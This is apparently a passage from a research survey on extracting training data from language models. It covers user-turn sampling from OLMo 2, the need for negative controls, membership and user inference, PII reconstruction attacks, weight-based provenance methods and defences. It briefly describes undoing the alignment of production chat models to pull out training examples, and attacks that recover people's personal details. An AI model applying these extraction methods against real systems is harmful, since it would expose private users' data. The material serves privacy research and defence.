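The large loss was in instruction following, where the officially released model scored 65.6%. Scores on competition mathematics also fell, but the extracted data gave better results on three tests. The extracted data was shorter, at about 850 million tokens compared with 1.3 billion.

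So the samples can replace much of the original collection for training, but this doesn't show that they are copies of it. Xu and colleagues had already trained good models on data sampled from Llama 3, and new questions generated by a model can be as useful as memorized ones. If the samples came from the 13-billion-parameter model, as in the main experiment, the smaller model was also learning from a stronger one, which could explain its better score in school mathematics.

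The filtering by Gemini 2.5 makes the result harder to interpret, because a third, more capable model helped select the new model's training data. This matters even more in the researchers' second experiment, which repeated the idea with reinforcement learning, because this kind of training depends on correct answers. The wrong price for the saris shows that unfiltered samples don't always provide them. The researchers trained a Qwen2.5 model on 57,000 problems, sampled 100,000 texts from it and had Gemini remove the invalid, incomplete or incorrect ones. A fresh copy of Qwen2.5 trained on 57,000 of the remaining problems reached comparable results on four mathematics tests.

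*Distillation* is the common practice of training one model on another's output. Barbero and colleagues conclude that if the first model repeats its training data, the second partly trains on that data too, even if its developer has never had access to it. This holds for any copies that are present in the output. To find out how much the copies contribute, researchers could replace every sample that scores above 0.95 with a lower-scoring one and train again. If the results hardly changed, the new model would be benefiting much more from the old model's abilities than from particular examples it had memorized.

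### Why the experiment needs a control

A high similarity score is evidence that a model memorized its training data only if a model that had never trained on that data would score lower. The October 2025 revision of Barbero and colleagues' paper includes no such control for OLMo 2 in its text or appendices. Its only baseline is an average similarity score of 0.857, from the same fine-tuned model with a shorter prompt.

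This gap is serious because the search covers so many examples. Suppose that a newly invented percentage problem has a one-in-100,000 chance of scoring above 0.95 against a randomly chosen training example. Among 939,000 examples, it would have about nine matches on average. If the matches were spread evenly across such problems, almost every new one would count as memorised. The real chance is unknown and must vary a lot between subjects, but we would expect it to be high for mathematics exercises that differ only in their names and numbers.

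*Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) recommends *negative controls*, which means running the same procedure on data the model wasn't trained on. Any extraction the procedure reports there is a false positive.

*Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) turns this check into a formal test. Jamie Hayes, who helped lead the OLMo study, is a co-author. The researchers gave the largest OLMo 2 base model the start of Wikipedia passages and checked whether it continued them exactly. It reproduced the next ten tokens for 7.54% of passages from its training data. The false-positive rate, calibrated on newer passages that it couldn't have seen, was 1.84%. Predictability alone would therefore account for about a quarter of the apparent memorisation.

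Their test could also replace a threshold chosen by hand. The researcher first scores *N* control texts that resemble the training data. For a training example *s*, the test then calculates

$$\hat p(s)=\frac{1+\text{number of controls that score at least as high as } s}{N+1}$$

If four of 999 controls score at least as high as the example, the result is 5/1,000, or 0.5%. A researcher who accepts a 1% false-positive rate would count this example as memorised. If the controls were easy to match, as new percentage problems might be, the threshold would rise automatically. The threshold for embeddings might then be 0.95 for some kinds of text and 0.99 for others.

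The cleanest control for OLMo 2 would be to fine-tune two copies of the model, each on a different half of the fine-tuning set. This should be feasible, since Barbero and colleagues had already fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter version on the whole set. They could then sample from both copies and compare each copy's samples with both halves. If a copy's samples were no closer to its own half than to the other, the high scores would reflect a style of question that both halves share.

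How they divided the data would determine what the experiment measured. If they assigned examples at random, one half might contain Emily and her sister while the other contained Emily and her brother, so only memory for the details of a particular example would produce a difference. If they kept all the versions of an exercise together, a difference would show only that the model had picked up that type of exercise from fine-tuning, which would still be useful to know.

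The same problem affects the choice of control texts. Cooper and colleagues reject a text as a control if the training data contains a near-duplicate of it, since the model has effectively seen it. If a 0.95 match counts as memorisation, nearly every new version of a common exercise has such a duplicate. Suitable controls would have to be types of exercise that the training set lacks, and those may also differ from its contents in other ways. With such a loose definition, it is hard to tell whether a model has remembered an exercise or learned how to write one.

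### Trade secrets and private details

That distinction may not matter much to a company that wants to protect its methods. Changing Emily's height from 55 to 54 inches makes the exercise no worse. Someone who collects thousands of near-copies can train on them directly, and can also learn what types of problems the developer used and how it laid them out. This is why Barbero and colleagues treat two texts with the same meaning as equally valuable.

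However, they could test the idea only on public data. Someone sampling from a model with private training data has nothing to compare the samples with, so they can't tell which samples are copied and which are made up. They might still get a useful training set, but they couldn't say with confidence what the developer's collection contained. They also couldn't infer its proportions from the samples, because the coverage is uneven.

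Personal privacy depends much more on exact details. A phone number with one wrong digit belongs to someone else or to nobody. A model trained on a message from a patient called Anna, born on 3 May, might write one from a patient called Anna, born on 9 June. The two messages' embeddings may be nearly identical, but the model hasn't revealed Anna's real birthday.

In *Reconstruction of Personally Identifiable Information from Proprietary Data in Supervised Fine-Tuned Models*, Furukawa and Oprea (2026) count an attack as successful only if it connects the right detail to the right person. Their attacker knows a person's name and tries to recover that person's email address, city or date of birth from a model fine-tuned on medical or legal conversations. To avoid being misled by common values, the attack compares how likely a date is after a description of the target with how likely it is after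 a neutral opening such as "The date of birth is". Even limited knowledge about the person's situation could make the attack substantially more successful.

Sampling from a bare template gives the attacker neither the name nor the context. It might produce a real person's details, but the attacker wouldn't know that they were real. The risk would be greater if the attacker already had a list of possible patients to check the details against.

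A near-copy can still expose someone if the facts in it identify them. A message about a rare disease, an unusual job and a small town could point to one person even if the model changed every word. Embeddings could help find such cases, but a person would have to check whether the identifying facts remain in the copy.

### Follow-up work and defences

No direct replication of the OLMo experiment or published reply to it seems to have appeared by December 2026. The closest later method is SIDE, from *Auditing Data Provenance in LLM Fine-tuning via Intrinsic Distributional Fingerprints* (2026), which aims to establish what data a fine-tuned model learned from. It begins by sending blank queries to question-answering models, so the user's message is left blank rather than sampled from the model.

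SIDE then tries to reach the less common parts of the training data. It turns an output into an embedding, adds noise, converts the result back into text and has another model clean that text up into a new query. Repeating this could cover the data more evenly than plain sampling does. But the other model would also have some influence over what the target writes about, so the collected texts would need the same kind of control.

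Defences against exact copying may not stop near-copies. *Mitigating Memorization Where It Happens* (2026) describes a method that changes a model's internal activity to stop it from reciting training text. In one test on a Pythia model, a weak version reduced exact copying but raised the share of outputs that were close in meaning but not exact copies from 30.7% to 35.6%. Some of these would probably have been exact copies without the method. According to the paper, this measure, a similarity above 0.8, can't distinguish leaked information from legitimate similarity. The OLMo study has the same problem.

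Szep and colleagues compared four ways to protect names in their hospital records and other documents. Differential privacy, which limits each training example's influence and adds noise, reduced one measure of leaked names by more than 60% on the discharge summaries, but training was unstable. Preference training that favoured text with names masked gave more consistent results, as did an unlearning method that makes chosen names less likely.

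These defences suit personal details better than trade secrets. All of them except differential privacy require the developer to mark the text that needs protection, which is feasible for names but not for a style of exercise. Differential privacy limits what the model learns from any one example, so it would do less to hide a layout that thousands of examples share. Removing duplicates from the training set can help, but Barbero and colleagues cite evidence that models also piece together information from texts that only partly overlap.

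There also seems to be no published case of bare-template sampling revealing a real user's private message. The clearest matches from OLMo 2 and Open-Reasoner-Zero are exercises. The personal details that Furukawa and Oprea recovered were synthetic additions to existing medical and legal questions. *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Language Models via Infilling* (2026) examines whether someone who knows a model's response could recover the private prompt behind it. Diffusion language models suit this attack because they can fill in a gap before existing text. But the researchers created the memorisation themselves by fine-tuning the models, using a loss that covered the prompts as well as the responses.

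UserLM-8b, which was trained on WildChat conversations to write as a user, would be a good model for a first test with real messages because its developers held some users out of the training data. A researcher could sample a million first messages from the version that needs no summary of the user's goal, then search for close matches among the messages of the training users and the held-out users. If the samples matched the training users' messages more closely, that would be evidence that the model had memorized real people's words. The researcher would still have to read the closest matches to see whether they contained anything private, since some could be common openings such as "Hello".

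## How this evidence compares with other training-data extraction

Sampling from an almost empty prompt is one of the oldest ways to get training data out of a large language model. In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2020) gave GPT-2, an early OpenAI text predictor, only the token that marks the start of a text and generated text from there. Other researchers have since started from a book, a person's writing or the model's weights. These methods need different kinds of access, and their results range from an exact paragraph to a rough percentage.

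### Exact copies from GPT-2

Carlini and colleagues could see GPT-2's output and the probability it gave to any text, but they didn't look inside the network. They generated 200,000 texts in each of three ways: from the start token alone, with a high temperature for the first few words, and from short scraps of web text. They then ranked the texts by six different scores, picked 100 for each combination of method and score, and searched the web for exact matches. OpenAI checked the 1,800 candidates against the training data. The researchers identified 604 memorised examples, 191 of them from the start token alone.

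Many of the false positives repeated one phrase, such as "I love you", over and over. Language models give such text a high probability whether or not it was in their training data. When the researchers ranked the start-token texts by how predictable they were to GPT-2, nine of the 100 they checked contained memorised text. The number rose to 59 when they looked for texts that were predictable to GPT-2 but that an ordinary compression program couldn't shrink much, since repeated phrases are easy to compress.

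The base model could give a similar second opinion on imagined users by showing which questions became unusually likely after post-training.

Web searches could confirm the copies because GPT-2 was trained on public web pages. They would rarely confirm even an exact copy from a private collection of prompts. But untargeted sampling can expose real people, since 16 of the memorised texts in the experiment contained private individuals' contact details.

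### Copies from commercial chat models

A model can leak its training data even when its weights are private. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from Aligned, Production Language Models*, Nasr, Rando and colleagues (2025) found ways to undo the alignment of commercial models such as ChatGPT and recovered thousands of training examples.

In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, an earlier version of this research, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) counted output as a copy only if at least 50 consecutive tokens exactly matched text in a nine-terabyte collection from the web. To choose that length, they compared the collection with news articles written later. Apart from direct quotations, no overlap was longer than 25 tokens, so they doubled that number to be safe. They also excluded repetitive output, such as long runs of spaces. The cutoff is therefore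 based on a measurement of how much unrelated texts overlap, which is missing for the near-copies that Barbero and colleagues counted.

This check can confirm only text that is also in the web collection. If a commercial model reproduced a private training prompt word for word, the researchers would have counted it as a miss. Their results are therefore strong evidence about web text from pre-training but much weaker evidence about the prompts a company wrote or bought. *Be Careful When Fine-tuning On Open-Source LLMs* reports that someone who had tampered with the base model could recover up to 94.9% of a developer's fine-tuning queries under ideal conditions.

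### Whole books from open-weight models

In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) started with the text instead of the model's output. They chose 200 books from Books3, a pirated collection that several developers had used for training, and measured how much of each book 14 open-weight models had memorised. This measurement requires the text of the book and the model's probability for every token.

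For each passage of 100 tokens, the researchers gave the model the first 50 and calculated the probability that it would continue with exactly the next 50. They counted the passage as extracted if the probability was at least 0.1%, then moved ten characters along and repeated the test. Even a probability of 0.1% requires the model to give each of the 50 correct tokens a probability of about 87% on average.

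Llama 3.1 70B had memorised *1984* and *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* almost entirely. Passages that the model would reproduce with a probability of at least 1% covered 91% of *Harry Potter*, but only 0.4% of the novel *Sandman Slim*. Across random passages from Books3, the extraction rate was about 0.6%. The average for a prompt collection could likewise be low even if the model has memorised a few of the prompts completely.

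As controls, the researchers tested Phi 4, which hadn't trained on whole copyrighted books, and tested Llama models on books published after the models were trained. The apparent copies in these tests were famous quotations, such as passages from the King James Bible and a line from a Barack Obama speech, and standard text such as copyright notices. The models had probably learned these words from other sources.

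As with other extracted text, a message from an imagined user may not come from the dataset it matches. A well-known arithmetic problem might match a developer's fine-tuning set exactly even though the model learned it from a website. An exact match is evidence that the model has seen the words, but it doesn't identify the collection they came from.

### How many samples a rare item takes

A model can memorise a passage without being likely to write it. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper and colleagues compared each of four books with a newer book by the same author, which the model couldn't have seen. By this standard, Llama 3.1 70B had memorised 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*. But someone who made 100,000 attempts at every passage could count on reproducing only 12.3% of the book exactly. The least likely memorised passages would take about 3 × 10²¹ attempts.

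Sampling user turns has the same limit. If the model writes an item with probability *p* in each sample, it fails to write it in all *n* samples with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance that the item appears at least once is therefore

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

*Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues, 2024) tested this formula on 250 Wikipedia examples by drawing 1,000 samples for each, and the results matched the formula. The table shows what the formula implies for user-turn sampling.

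| Probability per sample | Chance of appearing in 1 million samples | Samples needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁵ | 99.995% | 300,000 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 63% | 3 million |
| 10⁻⁷ | 9.5% | 30 million |
| 10⁻⁸ | 1.0% | 300 million |

Some of Open-Reasoner-Zero's practice questions reached a probability of about 10⁻⁵ after reinforcement learning, so a million samples would almost certainly include each of them. A private message with a probability of 10⁻⁸ would probably not appear. But if the training data contained 10,000 such messages, about 100 would appear, so the model can expose somebody even when the risk to each person is low.

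Sampling 300 million user messages would cost only about $1,100 at the rate estimated earlier for the smaller Llama 3 model. Recognising the private message among them is much harder, because it would appear about three times, the other messages may look just as real, and an outsider has no original to compare it with.

Someone who has the original message can calculate its probability without sampling, by putting it after the user label and running the model once. This works even if the probability is 10⁻²⁰. They would still have to compare the result with the probabilities of similar messages the model hasn't trained on.

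The formula also covers near-copies if *p* is the total probability of all versions that count as close enough. When Cooper and colleagues allowed up to five token changes per passage, the share of *The Da Vinci Code* that 100,000 attempts could recover rose from 12.3% to at least 18.7%.

It is hard to tell when sampling has found most of the training data a model can reproduce. In the 2023 study by Nasr and colleagues, a billion tokens of output from the open model GPT-Neo 6B contained about 590,000 different 50-token strings copied from training data. Generating 500 times as much output brought the number above 30 million. The researchers considered estimating the total the way ecologists count fish, by marking one catch and seeing how many marked fish appear in the next. The estimates were much too low because a model writes some memorised strings far more often than others. So even if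 the matches in an auditor's second million user turns mostly repeat those in the first million, many rarer copies could still be missing.

### Whether a particular text or person contributed

*Membership inference* means judging whether a particular record was part of a model's training data. The investigator already has the record and gets only that judgment. *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (Shokri, Stronati and colleagues, 2016) showed that commercial classification models could be vulnerable even to someone who saw only their predictions. In language models, the usual sign of membership is that the model predicts a text unexpectedly well, so a text that is predictable for another reason can be a false positive.

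Membership inference, which tests whether a text was in a model's training data, works poorly on pre-training data. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, applied one of the strongest tests to models with up to 1 billion parameters. In practical settings its AUC stayed below 0.7. AUC is the chance that a text from the training data scores higher than one from outside it, so guessing gives 0.5.

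*Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) reports that fine-tuning data, which includes alignment data, is more exposed than pre-training data. It also warns that tests that seem to identify pre-training data often detect some other difference between texts inside and outside the training set. For example, if all the outside texts are newer, a test may only be detecting their age.

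Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) make a more basic objection in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*. A convincing proof needs a low false-positive rate, and measuring that rate requires knowing how the model would behave if it had never trained on the text. Outsiders can't learn this because they can't retrain a large model. The researchers do accept data extraction as proof, along with membership tests that use watermarked text or *canaries*, which are special strings the owner plants in the data before training.

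Near-duplicates make it hard to tell whether a text was in the training data, even when that data is public. *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* (2026) points out that a text from outside the training set may overlap heavily with one inside it, while a slightly reworded training text no longer matches the original. The problem about Emily's height fits both descriptions, since the model's version is new but reuses nearly all of its wording from existing text.

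*User inference* asks a broader question: did any of a person's writing go into the training data, even if the texts available for testing did not? The newest method comes from Liu, Zou and Zhu (2026), in *Source-balanced Capped Fisher*. It scores each available text *x* by how much more predictable it became after a training update:

$$S(x)=\frac{\log p_{\text{after}}(x)-\log p_{\text{before}}(x)}{\text{number of tokens in } x}$$

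The method then compares these scores with those of people who definitely didn't contribute to the update. It limits how much any one text can count, so that a single odd email doesn't outweigh a consistent pattern across several. The investigator needs the model's probabilities before and after the update, some of the person's writing, and a comparison group.

Liu and colleagues tested the method on Reddit comments, news articles, Enron emails and comments by software developers. The AUC ranged from 0.63 to 0.83. At a 10% false-positive rate, the method detected between 17% and 33% of contributors. If 100 of 1,000 Reddit users had contributed, it would flag about 17 of them and about 90 of the others, so roughly five out of six flags would be wrong.

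Stricter tests need larger comparison groups. In three of the four experiments, the final decision relied on 59 sources that had not contributed data, so the lowest possible chance of a false alarm was one in 60. The comparison group must also resemble the person being tested. Liu and colleagues suggest using accounts created after the update, but those accounts' owners may write about newer events, which could make an older account look suspicious.

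User inference could help where sampled user turns can't, because it doesn't require the model to reproduce anything recognisable from the person. However, the experiments used a model with only 125 million parameters, fine-tuned on documents. If a chat model's developer masks the users' words during training, each person may leave a weaker trace.

*Dataset Usage Inference without Shadow Models or Held-out Data* (Łapacz, Pawlak and colleagues, 2026) describes a related method, which estimates how much of a given dataset a developer used to train a model. In tests on image generators, the average error was below 10 percentage points for most models. A version for language models could help a company that suspects a competitor of training on its prompts, but not an outsider who has never seen those prompts.

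### Working back from the weights

Someone with both a chat model and its base model can compare their weights directly. In *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights* (2025), Morris, Yin and colleagues search a public collection for documents that would have moved the base model's weights towards those of the fine-tuned model. Their program calculates how a small training step on each document would change the weights, then builds a set of documents whose combined effect is in that direction.

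The method finds substitutes for the training data, not the data itself. In one test, the target model had learned to sort news stories by topic, and the program could choose only from Wikipedia passages. A new model trained on 1,000 of the chosen passages sorted 80% of the stories correctly, compared with 65% for random passages and 88% for the original training data.

In a second test, the researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B on web documents. Training a new model on the chosen substitutes reduced its perplexity from 3.31 to 2.30, close to the 2.01 it reached with the real data. But the substitutes' vocabulary overlapped with the real data by 85.0%, about the same as random documents (85.1%), so a dataset can be useful without resembling the original much.

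Huang, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *WARP*, use the weights to estimate proportions instead. They create a series of models part of the way between the base model and the fine-tuned one. At each point, they test whether training on examples from a given category would move the weights further towards the fine-tuned model. If −*g* is the change that one example calls for and *v* is the remaining distance to the fine-tuned weights, the example's score is

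$$m=\frac{(-g)\cdot v}{\lVert v\rVert}$$

The researchers average these scores within each category, then convert the averages into shares. The better version of the method learns this conversion from extra models fine-tuned on known mixtures.

| Model | Average error, WARP | Average error, membership inference | Average error, assuming equal shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 4.6 points | 6.3 points | 15.4 points |
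| GPT-2 | 10.4 points | 14.1 points | 15.4 points |

These averages cover four datasets with three to ten categories each. On the dataset with ten, the GPT-2 error was 6.4 points, barely better than the 6.9 points from assuming equal shares. Errors of this size would overwhelm an estimate of a small group such as hostile users. The researchers also had labelled examples from the same source as the training data, which an outsider studying private prompts would lack. They haven't tested the method on large chat models, whose weights also reflect preference optimisation and reinforcement learning.

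Weight-based methods may have an advantage over sampling. In the news-sorting test by Morris and colleagues, the training loss covered only the labels, not the stories, but the method still found useful documents using the weights. A similar method might be able to estimate the share of hostile prompts from their effect on the answers, even if the developer excluded the users' words from the loss and the model rarely imagines a hostile user. Nobody seems to have tried this.

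### Which claims need a second method

User-turn sampling can show on its own what a model writes under the user label and how often. It is also a good test of whether a stranger could get a particular text out of the model, because the prompt reveals nothing about that text. Some other extraction tests use prompts that reveal part or all of the text. In one of Cooper and colleagues' experiments, OLMo 2 repeated passages on request equally well whether or not they came from its training data. Instruction-following of this kind can't explain a long, distinctive message that follows a bare user label.

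Finding a message in the training data is good evidence that the model memorized it only if the message is long or distinctive. When Cooper and colleagues tested exact 50-token continuations of Wikipedia passages, OLMo 2 reproduced 0.74% of those from its training data and 0.04% of the newer ones. The 0.04% was a single match, on text the model had probably seen. At ten tokens, false positives were common. The question about building a nest is roughly that length, so finding it in a training set would be little evidence of memorization.

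Researchers can't tell whether a near-copy was memorised without a control model that hasn't trained on the data. To show that a copy came from post-training, they also need the base model or the earlier training data. If the alignment data is private, even an exact copy can't be confirmed unless the developer or the message's author recognises it.

Canaries would avoid that problem. Before training, a developer could add random 20-letter strings to some user messages, repeat each a known number of times, and then sample user turns from the finished model. The model would have almost no chance of generating one of these strings by accident, so any that appeared would be proof of a leak. Comparing how often the recovered and unrecovered strings were repeated would show how many times a message has to occur before sampling can recover it.

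Estimating the make-up of the training data from user turns requires knowing how the developer trained the model. In their medical study, Huang and colleagues estimated the shares of women accurately only when the loss covered the patients' words, and Luo and colleagues' correction for classifier errors doesn't solve that problem. An estimate from the model's weights would be a useful check because it doesn't depend on the user turns the model writes. If the estimated share of hostile users were 1% from the samples and 20% from the weights, a likely explanation would be masking of user turns in the loss or the model's tendency to avoid writing harmful text.

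The table compares the methods, starting with the strongest proof that a model trained on a particular item.

| Method | Exact item | Near-copy | Proportion of the training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing a known text, with controls | Strong | Strong | None |
| Matching output against public data | Strong for 50 tokens or more | Not tested | None |
| User-turn sampling, public training data | Strong for long, distinctive matches | Weak without a control model | Possible to check, but untested for general chat models |
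| User-turn sampling, private training data | Unconfirmed without the original | Unconfirmed without the original | Moderate if the loss covered the user's words, otherwise weak |
| Membership inference | Weak unless the owner planted canaries | Weak | Moderate on BERT, poor on GPT-2 |
| User inference | None, but weak evidence that a person contributed | None | None |
| Finding substitute data from the weights | None | None | None |
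| Estimating mixtures from the weights | None | None | Moderate in small tests with few categories |
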